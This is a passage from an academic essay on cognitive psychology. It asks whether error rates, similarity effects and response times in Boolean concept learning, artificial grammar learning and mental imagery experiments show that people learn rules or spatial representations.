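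In Type II, an observer who knows none of the features has 1 bit of uncertainty, and learning any one feature doesn't reduce it. Knowing both colour and shape removes the uncertainty, but knowing size and one of the others leaves it at 1 bit. Knowing all three features leaves none. The total for an observer who always picks the most informative features is therefore 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. For one who picks features at random, the third term averages ⅔, so the total is 2.67.

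| Type | Feldman's length | Shortest length | Uncertainty with the best features | Average uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| II | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.67 |
| III | 6 | 4 | 2.31 | 2.37 |
| IV | 6 | 5 | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| V | 6 | 6 | 2.31 | 2.60 |
| VI | 10 | 10 | 3 | 3 |

The totals for the best features give the usual order. They also correlate with Feldman's lengths at 0.98, so the difficulty of these six types barely helps decide between the two measures.

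Pape and colleagues compared their measure with Boolean complexity on a larger set of human data covering the same six families. Their measure ranked the concepts as accurately as Boolean complexity in five families, and more accurately in the largest, which has 19 types (a rank correlation of 0.91 against 0.79). Its advantage was less clear in predicting the error rates themselves. Boolean complexity explained more of the variance in three families, including the original six types (97% against 88%), but much less in the largest family (69% against 92%).

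The average uncertainties in the last column predict a different order, in which Type II is the second hardest instead of the second easiest. This order appears when adults classify objects by features that are hard to attend to separately, such as the brightness and saturation of a colour. In that case, the average uncertainties explained 97% of the variance. Type II was also harder than Types III to V for four rhesus monkeys, and it was the hardest of the four types given to children aged three, five and eight. The formulas are the same in all these experiments, so their length cannot explain why the order changes.

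Even adults who classify ordinary shapes may not find Type II easier than Types III to V. Kurtz and colleagues found an advantage for Type II only when the instructions encouraged people to look for rules or attend to particular features. Scores on Type II fell into two clusters, with some people learning it very fast and others slowly. This suggests that some people discover the rule, in which case the average difficulty of Type II depends on how many of them are in the sample.

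*Exemplar models*, which psychologists have also applied to the learning of artificial grammars, store individual examples and classify an object by its similarity to them. In Type II, each object has three neighbours that differ from it in a single feature, and only one of them is in the same category. In Types III and IV, an average of one and a half of the three are in the same category. A learner who relied on overall similarity should therefore find Type II harder, as the monkeys did. But a learner who stopped attending to size would see pairs of identical objects, with both members of each pair in the same category, and would find Type II much easier.

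ALCOVE, an exemplar model from 1992, learns in this way which features to attend to. It reproduces the usual order of difficulty, but without attention learning, Type II is harder for it than Types III to V. So one model reproduces both patterns without storing a formula. Attention plays roughly the same role in ALCOVE as choosing the best features does in the entropy measure.

*Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts* found that, for categories with up to four features, the length of a category's formula correlated with the effort a simple neural network needed to learn it. The paper concludes that theories based on logical formulas and theories based on networks have similar empirical content for Boolean categories. Difficulty that rises with formula length is therefore poor evidence that the learner builds formulas.

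### Models that keep the rules

People who simplify what they learn might look for the shortest overall description of the examples, counting both the rule and any exceptions to it, rather than the shortest exact formula. This principle, called *minimum description length*, can favor a simple rule with one exception over a complicated rule with none. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, tested this account on categories that varied along two dimensions, some regular and others highly irregular, and found that it described people's performance well. This makes the theory more plausible as psychology, but the evidence is again a correlation between performance and description length.

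*A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum, Feldman et al., 2008) made more demanding predictions. Its model, Rational Rules, assumes that people represent concepts as logical rules but are often unsure which rule is correct.

The model starts with a grammar that builds rules by a series of random choices, such as whether to add a condition and which feature to mention. Long rules need more choices, so they have lower prior probabilities. When there are four features, a particular one-condition rule has a prior probability of 1.7 × 10⁻³, while a four-condition rule that mentions each feature once has a prior probability of 5.9 × 10⁻⁸. A four-condition rule that mentions one feature twice and leaves another out has a higher prior probability, 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, because the grammar gives higher probability to rules that reuse features.

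The model then takes account of the examples. For a rule F that misclassifies Q of them,

P(F | examples) ∝ P(F) × e^(−bQ),

where b determines how heavily an error counts against the rule. A low b lets the model treat awkward examples as flukes. To classify a new object, the model combines the verdicts of all the rules, weighted by their probabilities.

With b set to 3, the predicted error rates for the six types were 0%, 17%, 24%, 24%, 25% and 48%, which is the usual order. The model correctly predicts more errors for Type III than for Type II, even though Goodman and colleagues give both types four-literal formulas. This is probably partly because the Type II formula mentions only two features and the Type III formula mentions three. With b set to 1, Type II becomes harder than Types III to V, as it is for adults who cannot easily separate the features. Goodman and colleagues were unsure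 whether this match was a real insight or an accident.

Average accuracy still doesn't favour rules over exemplars. In one well-known task, people learn to sort nine objects into two categories and then classify seven new ones. The Rational Rules model explained 98% of the variance in people's average answers for all sixteen objects, and an exemplar model explained 96%.

Individuals' answers are more revealing. Each person's classifications of the seven new objects form a pattern, and Goodman and colleagues tried to predict how common 36 of these patterns were. A model given the average answer for every object, but which treated each answer as independent, explained only 24% of the variance. Rational Rules explained 85% by assuming that each person holds a single rule, drawn at random according to its probability. RULEX explained 86%, with more adjustable parameters.

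This is better evidence for rules than average difficulty is, because it concerns which answers the same person gives together. But both of the models compared use rules, so the comparison leaves open how well an exemplar model could do if it allowed for differences between people.

Goodman and colleagues also ran an experiment that required people to generalise. Forty-seven students saw three to six members of a category and two non-members, then classified all 128 objects that seven two-valued features can produce, at least 120 of which were new to them. With the same settings for everyone, the model predicted people's answers better than chance in 85% of the 140 runs.

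In one run, 97% of a participant's answers matched a rule about the fifth feature. That rule misclassified one of the five training examples, while a rule about the first feature would have sorted all five correctly. The participant was clearly using the fifth feature to classify new cases, which Feldman's experiment could not have shown. But because the rule is so simple, an exemplar model could produce nearly the same answers if all its attention were on that feature and it always chose the more likely category.

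### Odd numbers by degree

Rational Rules also explains how strict rules can produce graded judgements. A person undecided between several rules will be most confident about objects that satisfy all of them. In the nine-object task, people put the first category's most typical object in that category 82% of the time, although it was not among the training examples.

Many psychologists had taken graded judgements as evidence against rules. In 1973 Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how good an example of a category various items were, and timed how quickly they confirmed that an item belonged. Psychologists usually interpreted such graded results to mean that a category like "fruit" has no definition, only a family resemblance among its members, some of which are closer to a central prototype than others. This argument has the same form as the one that infers rules from difficulty. A concept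 without a definition would produce graded responses, people give graded responses, and so the concept has no definition.

In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) tried the same methods on concepts that do have definitions. They used four categories from earlier work on prototypes (sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable) and four that seemed well defined (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure). Their first experiment repeated Rosch's rating task, and people gave graded ratings for all eight categories. The second repeated the timing task, and for both kinds of category, people were faster to confirm that an item was a member when it was more typical.

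To test whether people give graded ratings because they think oddness is a matter of degree, Armstrong and colleagues asked new participants in a third experiment whether membership of each category came in degrees. These participants judged categories such as odd number to be well defined, but then still gave graded ratings.

*Prototype theory and the importance of literary form for moral imagination* describes a widely cited experiment of this type in which people rated 2, 4, 8 and 1,000 as much "evener" than 34 or 106. Faced with such a strange question, participants may have judged how common the numbers were, or how easy they were to calculate with, instead of whether they belonged to the category of even numbers.

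So graded responses are about as likely for a concept with a definition as for one without. Fruit may still lack a definition, but these tasks cannot show that it does. The Rational Rules explanation doesn't apply to odd numbers, because people who know the definition aren't undecided between competing rules. Armstrong and colleagues suggested instead that a concept may have two parts, a core and a separate procedure for identifying members. Someone could then know exactly what makes a number odd and still recognise 3 more readily than 447. *A Mental Odd-Even Continuum Account* considers the more radical possibility that the mind represents some numbers as more odd or more even than others.

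People who know a definition don't always apply it. *The difficulties of executing simple algorithms* (2013) reports that educated adults often deny that scalene triangles, whose sides all differ in length, are triangles, and that some call 798 an odd number. They made these mistakes even in untimed tasks and even when they could state the definition in full, so a tendency to fall back on typical features when rushed can't fully explain them. Someone who can define an odd number but calls 798 odd is not following the definition on that occasion, although Quine was willing to say that a rule guides people if they can state it.

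## Artificial grammars and the rules people seem to learn

Unlike people who call 798 odd despite being able to state the rule, the people whom the psychologist Arthur Reber described in 1967 seemed to follow rules that they could not state. In Reber's task, participants first memorise strings of letters, such as MSSVS and VXSVS. They then learn that a set of rules, or grammar, generated the strings, and they sort new strings into those that obey the rules and those that break them. With the most widely used strings, participants in different experiments have got from 64% to about 80% right, where guessing would give 50%. But Curtis (2017) explains in *Reinterpreting selective impairments in memory* that when researchers ask for the rules, participants either say that they don't know them or give rules that fit neither the grammar nor their own answers.

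The rules form a *finite-state grammar*, a set of states joined by one-way routes, each of which adds a letter to the string. A toy grammar with three states might work like this:

- From state 1, where every string starts, write M and go to state 2, or write V and go to state 3.
- From state 2, write T and stay there, or write X and go to state 3.
- From state 3, write V and go to state 2, or write T and stop.

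The shortest string is VT. Going through all three states in order gives MXT, and staying at state 2 for one extra letter gives MTXT. The five-letter strings are MTTXT, MXVXT and VVTXT. The grammar cannot produce MXXT, because X always leads to state 3, where the next letter must be V or T.

Reber concluded that participants unconsciously learn the structure of the grammar. Abrams and Reber (1988) described the resulting knowledge as "abstract and rule-governed". Redington and Chater (1996) point out in *Transfer in Artificial Grammar Learning* that "abstract" can mean several things. Someone who sees a letter instead of a pattern of light and dark is already abstracting, and so is someone who notices that many of the strings contain MS. Nobody disputes that people do both, but Reber made the stronger claim that people learn a structure that does not depend on the particular letters.

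### Redundancy

Some grammars constrain their strings more tightly than others, and *redundancy* measures how tightly. A choice among k equally likely letters carries log₂ k bits of uncertainty. At every state of the toy grammar there are two possible letters, so if both are equally likely, someone who knows the current state has 1 bit of uncertainty about the next letter. If any of the four letters could come next, the uncertainty would be 2 bits. The redundancy is the proportion of that uncertainty that the grammar removes:

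R = 1 − H / H_max = 1 − 1/2 = 50%.

A grammar that allowed three of the four letters at every state would have a redundancy of 1 − 1.58/2, or 21%. One that allowed a single letter at every state would be 100% redundant and would produce the same string every time.

In *Applying an exemplar model to the artificial-grammar task* (2009), Jamieson and Mewhort varied the redundancy of the grammar and the amount of training. Participants judged new strings better when they had more training and when the grammar was more redundant, though they still couldn't describe the grammar. The correlation with redundancy is weak evidence that people learn a grammar. It would appear if people learn rules and find strict rules easier to learn, but it would also appear if they only remember the strings or parts of them, because the strings of a redundant grammar resemble one another more and repeat the same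 groups of letters. Jamieson and Mewhort reproduced their results with a computer model that stores strings and contains no grammar.

### Fragments and whole strings

In *Synthetic grammar learning*, Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) proposed that people mostly learn which pairs of letters occur. The toy grammar allows nine of the 16 possible pairs: MT, MX, TT, TX, VT, VV, VX, XT and XV. Someone who had memorised these could reject MXXT because XX is unfamiliar. But they would accept VTXT, because all its pairs are familiar and it starts and ends with permitted letters. VTXT is ungrammatical because a string that begins with VT has to stop there.

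The two accounts therefore predict different mistakes. Someone who knew the whole grammar would reject both strings, but someone who knew only pairs would wrongly accept the second. *Unconfounding Similarity and Rules in Artificial Grammar Learning* (Bailey and Pothos, 1998) reports that Perruchet and Pacteau found people made more errors on strings with legal pairs in illegal positions than on strings with illegal pairs. In *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning* (Dienes, Broadbent and Berry, 1991), participants judged isolated parts of strings, and these judgements were enough to account for how well they classified whole strings.

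Jamieson and Mewhort's model is instead an exemplar model, which compares new strings with whole strings in memory. It applies MINERVA 2, a general model of memory that Hintzman (1986) used to explain how people learn concepts. In MINERVA 2, each experience leaves its own trace, and people derive abstract knowledge from the traces only when they need it.

Each letter is a random list of +1s and −1s, and a string is the lists for its letters joined end to end. Every studied string becomes a row of a memory matrix M. The model stores each number in the row with probability L and otherwise replaces it with 0, which represents something forgotten. At test, the model compares the new string p with every row i:

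Sᵢ = (1 / n_R) Σⱼ pⱼMᵢⱼ,

where n_R is the number of places at which the row or the new string has a value other than 0. It then cubes the similarity to find how strongly the new string activates the row:

Aᵢ = Sᵢ³.

Cubing makes close matches count for much more than distant ones. A similarity of 0.9 gives an activation of 0.73, and a similarity of 0.3 gives only 0.03. The memory returns an *echo*, the sum of all the rows weighted by their activations:

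cⱼ = Σᵢ AᵢMᵢⱼ.

The model can base its judgement on the total activation, I = Σᵢ Aᵢ, or on how closely the echo matches the new string, measured by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(c, p) = Σⱼ cⱼpⱼ / (√Σⱼ cⱼ² √Σⱼ pⱼ²).

The higher the value, the more likely the model is to call the string grammatical.

Suppose that the model has studied MTTXT and MXVXT and stored them perfectly. The lists for two different letters have a similarity of 0 on average, so the similarity of two strings is roughly the proportion of places where they have the same letter. Three new strings then give these results:

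| New string | Grammatical? | Similarity to MTTXT | Similarity to MXVXT | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VVTXT | Yes | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| MTVTX | No | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| MXTXT | No | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.02 |

The model correctly rates VVTXT above MTVTX without encoding any of the grammar's rules. It can score above chance in this way whenever grammatical strings resemble the studied ones more than ungrammatical strings do. But it rates MXTXT highest, even though that string is ungrammatical.

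Redington and Chater describe experiments in which participants were more likely to accept a new string if it differed by only one letter from a string they had studied. But Barbara Knowlton and Larry Squire found that this effect disappeared when the similar and dissimilar strings contained equally common pairs and triples of letters, which suggests that people were relying on these fragments.

Jamieson and Mewhort also tested their model on individual test strings and on a string-completion task, both of which are more demanding than matching average accuracy. But the first version of the model, which tied each letter to its place in the string, failed to reproduce the results of three other experiments. A revised version, in which each trace combines groups of letters, reproduced them, but it is harder to distinguish from a theory of fragments.

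The model has also weakened an argument based on amnesia. Knowlton and colleagues found that patients with amnesia sorted grammatical from ungrammatical strings about as well as other people, but were much worse at recognising the strings they had studied. They inferred that a separate, undamaged memory system supports the sorting. Curtis describes simulations in which lowering L, so that everything is stored less well, harmed recognition more than sorting. The patients' results can therefore be explained without a separate system that stores rules.

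### Whether grammaticality adds anything

If people know the rules, whether a string is grammatical should help predict their answers even after researchers control for its fragments and its similarity to studied strings. To test this, Knowlton and Squire designed a set of test strings in which half contained many pairs and triples that were common in training and half contained few. Each half was evenly divided between grammatical and ungrammatical strings. Participants accepted strings more often when the fragments were common, but also when the strings were grammatical.

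In *Learning artificial grammars*, Kinder and Assmann (2000) repeated the experiment with 20 students and again found both effects. They then used regression, which serves the same purpose as partial correlation. Grammaticality still had a small effect (p = 0.047) when the regression included eight surface properties, including whether the first letter was familiar and whether the string had a familiar pattern of repetitions. When they added the presence of individual letters, the effect was no longer significant (p = 0.079).

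They took this as a sign that single letters had caused at least part of the effect. But the estimated effect fell only from 0.119 to 0.102, so the new letters explained little of it. The result is better described this way: the evidence for grammaticality was already weak and became slightly weaker.

In their second experiment, the students studied 125 different strings instead of 23, in case rule learning needs more examples. They then accepted ungrammatical strings more often than grammatical ones. The grammatical test strings happened to contain more of the two letters that had been rarest in training, and students tended to reject strings with those letters. This accounted for about half of the reversal. Kinder and Assmann could not explain the rest and concluded that their equation was still missing some surface property.

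They also used people's confidence to test how the judgements work. Reber had proposed that people either know whether a string is grammatical or guess. Suppose that they know this for a proportion π of the grammatical strings and guess about all the others. A *hit* is a grammatical string that someone accepts, and a *false alarm* is an ungrammatical string that someone accepts, so

P(hit) = π + (1 − π) P(false alarm).

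This equation traces a straight line as people become more willing to accept strings. If they rely instead on a graded feeling of familiarity, the line is curved, but in the simplest case converting both probabilities to z-scores makes it straight with a slope of 1. Using ratings on a six-point scale, Kinder and Assmann found slopes of 1.11 and 1.06 in the two experiments. Neither differed significantly from 1, and there was no significant curvature.

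This favours a graded process, though only 20 people took part in each experiment, so small departures would have been hard to detect. It counts against only one version of the rule theory, since the Rational Rules model, for example, uses strict rules but gives graded answers.

Bailey and Pothos were concerned that researchers could keep inventing measures of similarity until the effect of grammaticality disappeared, so they asked participants how similar the test items looked. They used Knowlton and Squire's strings, but turned each letter into a shape, with later shapes enclosing earlier ones. After training, 16 people classified new figures, getting 56% right, and then rated the similarity of pairs of figures on a nine-point scale. A model that classified each figure by its rated similarity to the training figures explained 42% of the variance in how often people accepted the test figures.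 Adding grammaticality raised this to 44%, which was not a significant improvement.

The usual analysis of the same data, which divides the strings into groups and compares the averages, had shown significant effects of both similarity and grammaticality. The correlation between the two properties was only 0.25 and not significant, but it was enough to make the result misleading.

In a second experiment, Bailey and Pothos replaced the letters with angles between connected lines. People were about as accurate as before, but this time adding grammaticality raised the explained variance from 59% to 70%, a significant improvement. The grammar and the underlying strings were the same, so the appearance of the figures must have changed what information people used. This is some of the better evidence that people learn more than similarity. But Bailey and Pothos use "rules" for any summary of the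 training items, including statistics about their parts, and they accept that another kind of knowledge could explain both effects.

### A new set of letters

Reber's strongest argument came from experiments that changed the letters between training and test. Someone who had studied MTTXT might see BKKFK, which has the same structure with B in place of M, K in place of T and F in place of X. None of the old letter pairs occurs in the new string, so memory for fragments seems useless. Yet people classify such strings slightly better than chance, usually getting 55% to 60% right.

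Redington and Chater argue that fragments could be enough after all. They built 15 deliberately simple models, most of which stored fragments of two or three letters from the training strings. At test, a model searched for a one-to-one match between new and old letters that made the string contain only known fragments. If the only known pairs were VX and XV, for example, BFBF would fit, with B standing for V and F for X, but BFFB would not, because neither known pair repeats a letter.

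Models that stored only pairs mostly scored at or near chance, but those that stored triples often did better than people. A model that stored triples and marked the start and end of each string scored 72% on the strings from one experiment, where people scored 59%, and 67% on those from another, where people scored 56%. In one experiment people did better, scoring 65% to the best model's 61%. But people could have used the same matching of letters throughout, which is easier than working out a new one for every test string, as the models did.

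An even simpler strategy works on the most widely used strings. Someone who notices that the first two letters of a string always differ, and rejects any test string where they match, will get 58% right.

These strategies do involve abstraction, since they compare patterns across different letters. But people can do all of it during the test, when they find out that the strings follow rules and have to make sense of unfamiliar letters. Someone who remembers MTTXT can work out at that point that its second and third letters are the same. Successful transfer therefore doesn't establish Reber's claim that people stored an abstract structure while memorising the strings.

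Jamieson, Nevzorova, Lee and colleagues (2016) offer a different explanation in *Information theory and artificial grammar learning*. Researchers can measure the redundancy of a single string as well as of a grammar. The grammatical test string SLLLLLLR contains six Ls. Its letter frequencies give an uncertainty of 1.06 bits, compared with 3 bits if all eight letters in the study's alphabet were equally common, so its redundancy is 65%. The ungrammatical string YNZPSRLP has seven different letters and a redundancy of only 8%. In the first experiment, the average redundancy calculated this way is 38% for the 20 grammatical test strings and 24% for the 20 ungrammatical ones.

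The grammatical strings were more redundant, so a person who simply preferred strings with more repetition would tend to choose them. In the first two experiments, which used different letters for training and test, the strings' average ratings correlated with this kind of redundancy at 0.47 and 0.77. Jamieson and colleagues warn that averaging across participants exaggerates these correlations. The correlations also can't separate the effect of redundancy from that of grammaticality.

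The next two experiments removed this problem. Each ungrammatical test string used the same letters as a grammatical one in a different order, and both kinds included strings with few, some or many repeated letter pairs. For example, BFJBFJ is grammatical and JBFJBF is not, but both contain two pairs that occur twice. Jamieson and colleagues concluded that redundancy predicted people's judgements and grammaticality did not. They suggest that people can't tell whether a string is grammatical, so people answer the easier question of whether it has a good pattern.

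A preference for well-patterned strings does not depend on the grammar of the training strings. If this preference fully explained transfer, people who had seen no training strings should do equally well. Redington and Chater therefore looked closely at experiments that had tested such people.

### People who were never trained

Most researchers compared their participants' scores with chance. Redington and Chater found that untrained people scored reliably above chance in two of five studies, with 56% and 57%, and another researcher told them of a group that scored as high as 60%. Because typical transfer scores are no higher than this, many published results were consistent with no transfer.

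They still thought transfer was probably real, because a few better controlled experiments had still found it. In one, people tested with new letters scored 59% and a control group scored 51%. In another, people trained on letter strings scored 56% when judging sequences of musical tones, and untrained people scored 49% on the same tones. A general preference for redundant strings can't explain these differences unless training strengthens it.

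However, subtracting an untrained group's score can mislead. Rolf Reber and Perruchet (2003) explain why in *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning*. Untrained people may rely on habits that trained people have given up. Suppose untrained people score 40% because they prefer a pattern that happens to be more common in the ungrammatical strings, and trained people score 50%. The trained group may have learned only that the pattern is irrelevant, but the 10-point difference would look like knowledge of the grammar.

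To test this, Reber and Perruchet gave the same strings to 30 trained and 30 untrained students. The untrained students tended to accept strings with fewer distinct letters and to reject strings in which a letter appeared twice in a row, perhaps because they assumed that such an obvious pattern couldn't be the one the experimenters had in mind. Five such simple properties, together with grammaticality, explained about two-thirds of the variation in how often the untrained students accepted each string, but only about a third for the trained students. With one of the two sets of letters, the trained students even preferred strings with more distinct letters.

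This result is some evidence against the idea that people mainly judge strings by how well patterned they look, because training seemed to remove that tendency. But the trained students saw the same letters at test as in training. People who have to judge completely new letters have less information to use and may rely on general patterns instead.

Whether people seem to have learned anything can also depend on the choice of control group. In a second experiment, students who had studied grammatical strings scored 55.3%, significantly more than the 48.8% of an untrained group. But students who had studied random strings scored 59.2%, and those who had studied scrambled versions of the grammatical strings scored 53.9%, neither of which differed significantly from 55.3%. A researcher would therefore conclude that people had learned the grammar only if the control group was untrained.

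Reber and Perruchet then used their own untrained students' preferences to predict the scores of 11 untrained groups in earlier studies. The predictions correlated with the actual scores at 0.74, so the same preferences had probably affected those studies too. In one study, the untrained group scored 45% and the trained group just under 54%, so more than half of the apparent learning came from the untrained group scoring below chance. The experiment with musical tones was less open to this criticism because its untrained group scored close to 50%.

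They advise using control groups mainly to check that the test strings are balanced, and making the controls' training as similar as possible to that of the other participants. Redington and Chater recommend training two groups on different grammars and giving both the same test, in which strings grammatical for one group are ungrammatical for the other. A third, untrained group can show whether the two kinds of string are easy to tell apart anyway.

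### Evidence that people learn rules

The better-controlled transfer experiments suggest that people can recognise a pattern in new letters, and Bailey and Pothos's second experiment suggests that similarity does not always explain their judgements. Neither result shows that people learn the grammar while they memorise the strings.

Asking people to state the rules would not show whether they had learned them earlier, because they might work out a rule only when asked. Redington and Chater suggest indirect tests, such as asking whether a string is old or new without mentioning rules, so that participants have no reason to start looking for them. If people's responses to new strings then depended on a structure independent of the letters, this would be better evidence that they had learned it earlier. Researchers would still have to rule out familiar fragments as the explanation.

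Another approach is to use a grammar whose rules are hard to replace with knowledge of fragments. In a *biconditional grammar*, each letter in the first half of a string determines the letter in the same position in the second half. In an eight-letter string, the first letter determines the fifth, the second determines the sixth, and so on. No pair or triple of neighbouring letters contains two letters linked by a rule.

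In *Similarity Effects in Artificial Grammar Learning*, Johnstone and Shanks used such a grammar to compare people who memorised strings with people who studied the same strings by testing hypotheses about the rules. In a longer series of experiments with this kind of grammar, published in 2001, they found that people who memorised the strings relied on fragments and sorted new strings no better than chance, while those who worked out the rules sorted them almost perfectly. The people who worked out the rules had learned an abstraction by deliberately looking for it, whereas Arthur Reber had proposed that such learning was unconscious.

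## Response times in mental imagery

The experiments on concepts and grammars mostly recorded which answers people gave. Psychologists who studied mental imagery in the 1970s also recorded how long people took to answer, much as researchers now count a language model's reasoning tokens. They used these times to argue about how the mind represents an imagined scene.

Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight adults pairs of drawings of objects made of ten cubes. In half of the pairs, the objects had the same shape but could face different ways. In the other half, one was a mirror image of the other, so no rotation could line them up. When the shapes were the same, the time people took to recognise this rose linearly with the angle between the objects, from about one second at 0° to between four and six seconds, depending on the person, at 180°.

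Shepard and Metzler also found that people were no faster when the object was rotated on the page than when it was rotated in depth. Rotation in depth changes the flat drawing much more, so people were probably not comparing the drawings as flat patterns.

Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) describe a similar experiment on scanning. Participants learned to draw a map of a fictional island with seven objects, such as a hut, a tree and a rock. The distances between the 21 possible pairs of objects all differed by at least half a centimetre. Participants then imagined the map, focused on one object and heard a word. If the word named another object on the map, they scanned to it and pressed a button when they reached it. The time they took again increased linearly with the distance between the two objects.

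In an earlier experiment by Stephen Kosslyn, longer distances across an imagined object also had more parts in between. Longer response times could therefore have come from the number of parts, since someone who had stored a chain of facts about which part is next to which would take longer to reach the end of a longer chain. Kosslyn and two colleagues then varied the distance and the number of letters in between separately, and found that each added to the time. In another experiment, people scanned an imagined face from the mouth to the eyes, and took longer when they had imagined the face larger. They learned which size to imagine only after the picture was gone, so how they had memorised it could not explain the difference.

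Kosslyn concluded that images have spatial properties of their own. Kosslyn's *On the Ontological Status of Visual Mental Images* compares the medium that holds them to a two-dimensional array in a computer. The memory chips contain no physical grid, but the computer retrieves the cells in a way that lets us call some adjacent and others far apart. Kosslyn's *The medium and the message in mental imagery* (1981) developed this into a theory in which images are temporary data structures in such a medium. The rival view was that people store *propositions*, abstract statements such as "the tree is six units east of the church", and use them for images and words alike.

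Inferring a spatial medium from response times has the same form as inferring long multiplication from multiplication errors. A person who scanned a spatial image at a steady speed would take longer to cover longer distances, and people do take longer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the apparent importance of analogue representations was a problem, though perhaps not a fatal one, for the view that the mind works like a digital computer.

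### What people know about seeing

In *Mental imagery*, Pylyshyn (2002) imagines a box that emits long and short pulses. A pair of short pulses usually comes before a single short one, except after a certain sequence. Nobody could explain this from the wiring, because the pulses spell English words in Morse code, and in English spelling, i usually comes before e except after c. If the box sent messages in another language, the pattern would change even though the wiring stayed the same.

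Pylyshyn thinks that the scanning times are like the pattern in the pulses. Asking people to imagine scanning a map invites them to simulate what would happen if they looked at a real one. They know that a longer distance takes longer to cross, so they make the imagined scan take longer too. Similarly, someone who imagines a full performance of the Minute Waltz should take about a minute, but we learn nothing from this about the medium in which people imagine music.

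Pylyshyn calls this knowledge of how things look and behave *tacit knowledge*, because people may have it without being able to state it. Budding used the term differently, for a shared cause inside a system. Tacit knowledge in Pylyshyn's sense can be wrong. His *Seeing and Visualizing* describes unpublished studies in which Ian Howard dropped metal rings behind a screen and asked people to catch them by poking a rod through a hole. People timed their catches as if rings fall at a constant speed and heavier ones fall faster, although falling rings accelerate and their weight makes no difference. Pylyshyn expects people to make the same mistakes in timing an imagined fall.

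Tacit knowledge could also explain another of Kosslyn's results. People found a cat's head faster than its claws when they answered from an image, but without imagery they were faster to confirm that a cat has claws, which are more strongly associated with cats. This is good evidence that the instruction to use imagery changes what people do, and it counts against the idea that they always search the same list of facts. But people also know that small details are harder to see, so they would produce the same result if they were simulating what happens when they look at a cat.

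### Changing the instructions

Pylyshyn proposed a test called *cognitive penetrability* to distinguish effects of knowledge from effects of a fixed mechanism. If an effect comes from people's beliefs, changing those beliefs or their understanding of the task should change the effect in a way that makes sense given the new beliefs. An effect of a fixed mechanism should not change in this way.

Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon showed people a map with a light at each location. Whenever one light came on, another went off. People then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the next light. The distance between the lights did not affect their response times. In a second experiment, people focused on one place on an imagined map, then on another, and gave the compass direction from the second place back to the first. They had to attend to the second place to answer, but distance again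 had no effect.

Richman, Mitchell and Reznick (1979) used a map with two roads of equal length, one with a sign reading "20 miles" and the other with a sign reading "80 miles". People took longer to scan the road marked "80 miles", although there should have been no difference.

Kosslyn and colleagues replied that people can obviously change their response times, but this does not show that they did so in the original experiments. Doing long division while scanning would also slow people down, but that would not show that ordinary scanning involves arithmetic. After their own experiments, Kosslyn and colleagues asked participants what they thought the purpose was. Those who mentioned distance and response time showed the same correlation between the two as everyone else did.

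Richman and colleagues had also found that people who merely read about a scanning experiment predicted longer times for longer distances. Kosslyn and colleagues showed that such predictions depend heavily on the wording of the description. They told 26 people that objects close together might be hard to see distinctly, and these people predicted 2.32 seconds for a short distance and 1.28 seconds for a long one, the opposite of the pattern in real experiments.

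These replies work better against the suspicion that participants were trying to please the experimenter than against Pylyshyn's objection. His claim is about what people know about seeing, and they could use that knowledge without any idea of what the experiment was testing. A study by Spoehr and Williams (1978) is more relevant to his objection. They asked people whether three landmarks on an imagined map lay in a straight line, without mentioning scanning, and response times still rose with distance. People therefore don't need to be told to scan, but this result is hard to reconcile with the compass experiment, in which they also had to work out a spatial relation. Perhaps checking whether landmarks lie in a line encourages people to trace it.

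I read the scanning results as weak evidence for a spatial medium, because the tacit knowledge account predicts most of them about as well. The experiment with lights shows that nothing forces people to pass through the points between two imagined places. There could still be a spatial medium, since people might jump from place to place within a spatial image.

### Why rotation is harder to explain away

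The rotation task is less open to this objection, because participants had to give a correct answer as fast as they could and had no reason to act out a slow turn. An abstract of a 1981 paper by Pylyshyn describes both scanning and rotation as sensitive to instructions and the form of the task, but by 2002 he accepted that the rotation effect was robust and probably not penetrable.

Pylyshyn denied that response times in mental rotation reveal a picture in the mind. Most people find the fourth letter after M by going through the letters one at a time, so they take longer to find a letter further on. They do this because they know which letter comes next, not because the alphabet has a length in the mind. People may likewise work out a rotation in small steps because working memory can handle only a little at once, whatever the format of the representation.

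Several experiments also provide evidence against the idea that people rotate a rigid image as a whole. Just and Carpenter (1976) tracked people's eyes and found that they looked back and forth between the two figures, checking particular features. Hochberg and Gellman (1977) used simpler figures and found no effect of angle when the figures had distinctive landmarks. In Pylyshyn's own experiments, people judged whether a small figure was part of a larger, rotated one. The apparent speed of rotation depended on the shape of the larger figure and on how natural a part of it the smaller figure was.

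Kosslyn and colleagues answered that an awkward part might slow the comparison after the rotation rather than the rotation itself. People might also choose a slower speed for harder cases, even though the mechanism that turns the image stays fixed. Their own theory held that images rotate piece by piece, so they did not need to defend the claim that images rotate as a whole.

### Anderson's argument

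Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behavioural data, including response times, could never establish whether images are pictures or propositions. A theorist can't predict behaviour from a representation without also specifying the processes that use it. Experiments therefore test the representation and the processes together, and a theorist who changes the representation can keep the same predictions by changing the processes.

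Anderson divides the processes into three. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus S into an internal state. Transformation, T, turns that state into another, and decoding, D, produces a response. The theory predicts the response

R = D(T(E(S))).

Now take a second kind of representation. Suppose that a function f translates every state of the first kind into a state of the second, without giving two states the same translation, and that its inverse f⁻¹ translates them back. Both must be computable. A rival theory can then use these processes:

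- E\*(S) = f(E(S)), which encodes the stimulus in the new format.
- T\*(x) = f(T(f⁻¹(x))), which translates a state back, transforms it as before and translates the result.
- D\*(x) = D(f⁻¹(x)), which translates a state back and produces the old response.

Each f⁻¹ cancels an f, so

D\*(T\*(E\*(S))) = D(T(E(S))).

The two theories predict the same response to every stimulus. Their processes also have the same number of steps, so they predict the same response times if each step takes equally long. The rival theory's translations would normally add time, but Anderson assumes that its basic operations could run faster to compensate. Nobody knew enough about the brain to rule this out, though a theorist can usually find a simpler process that gives the same results without translating anything.

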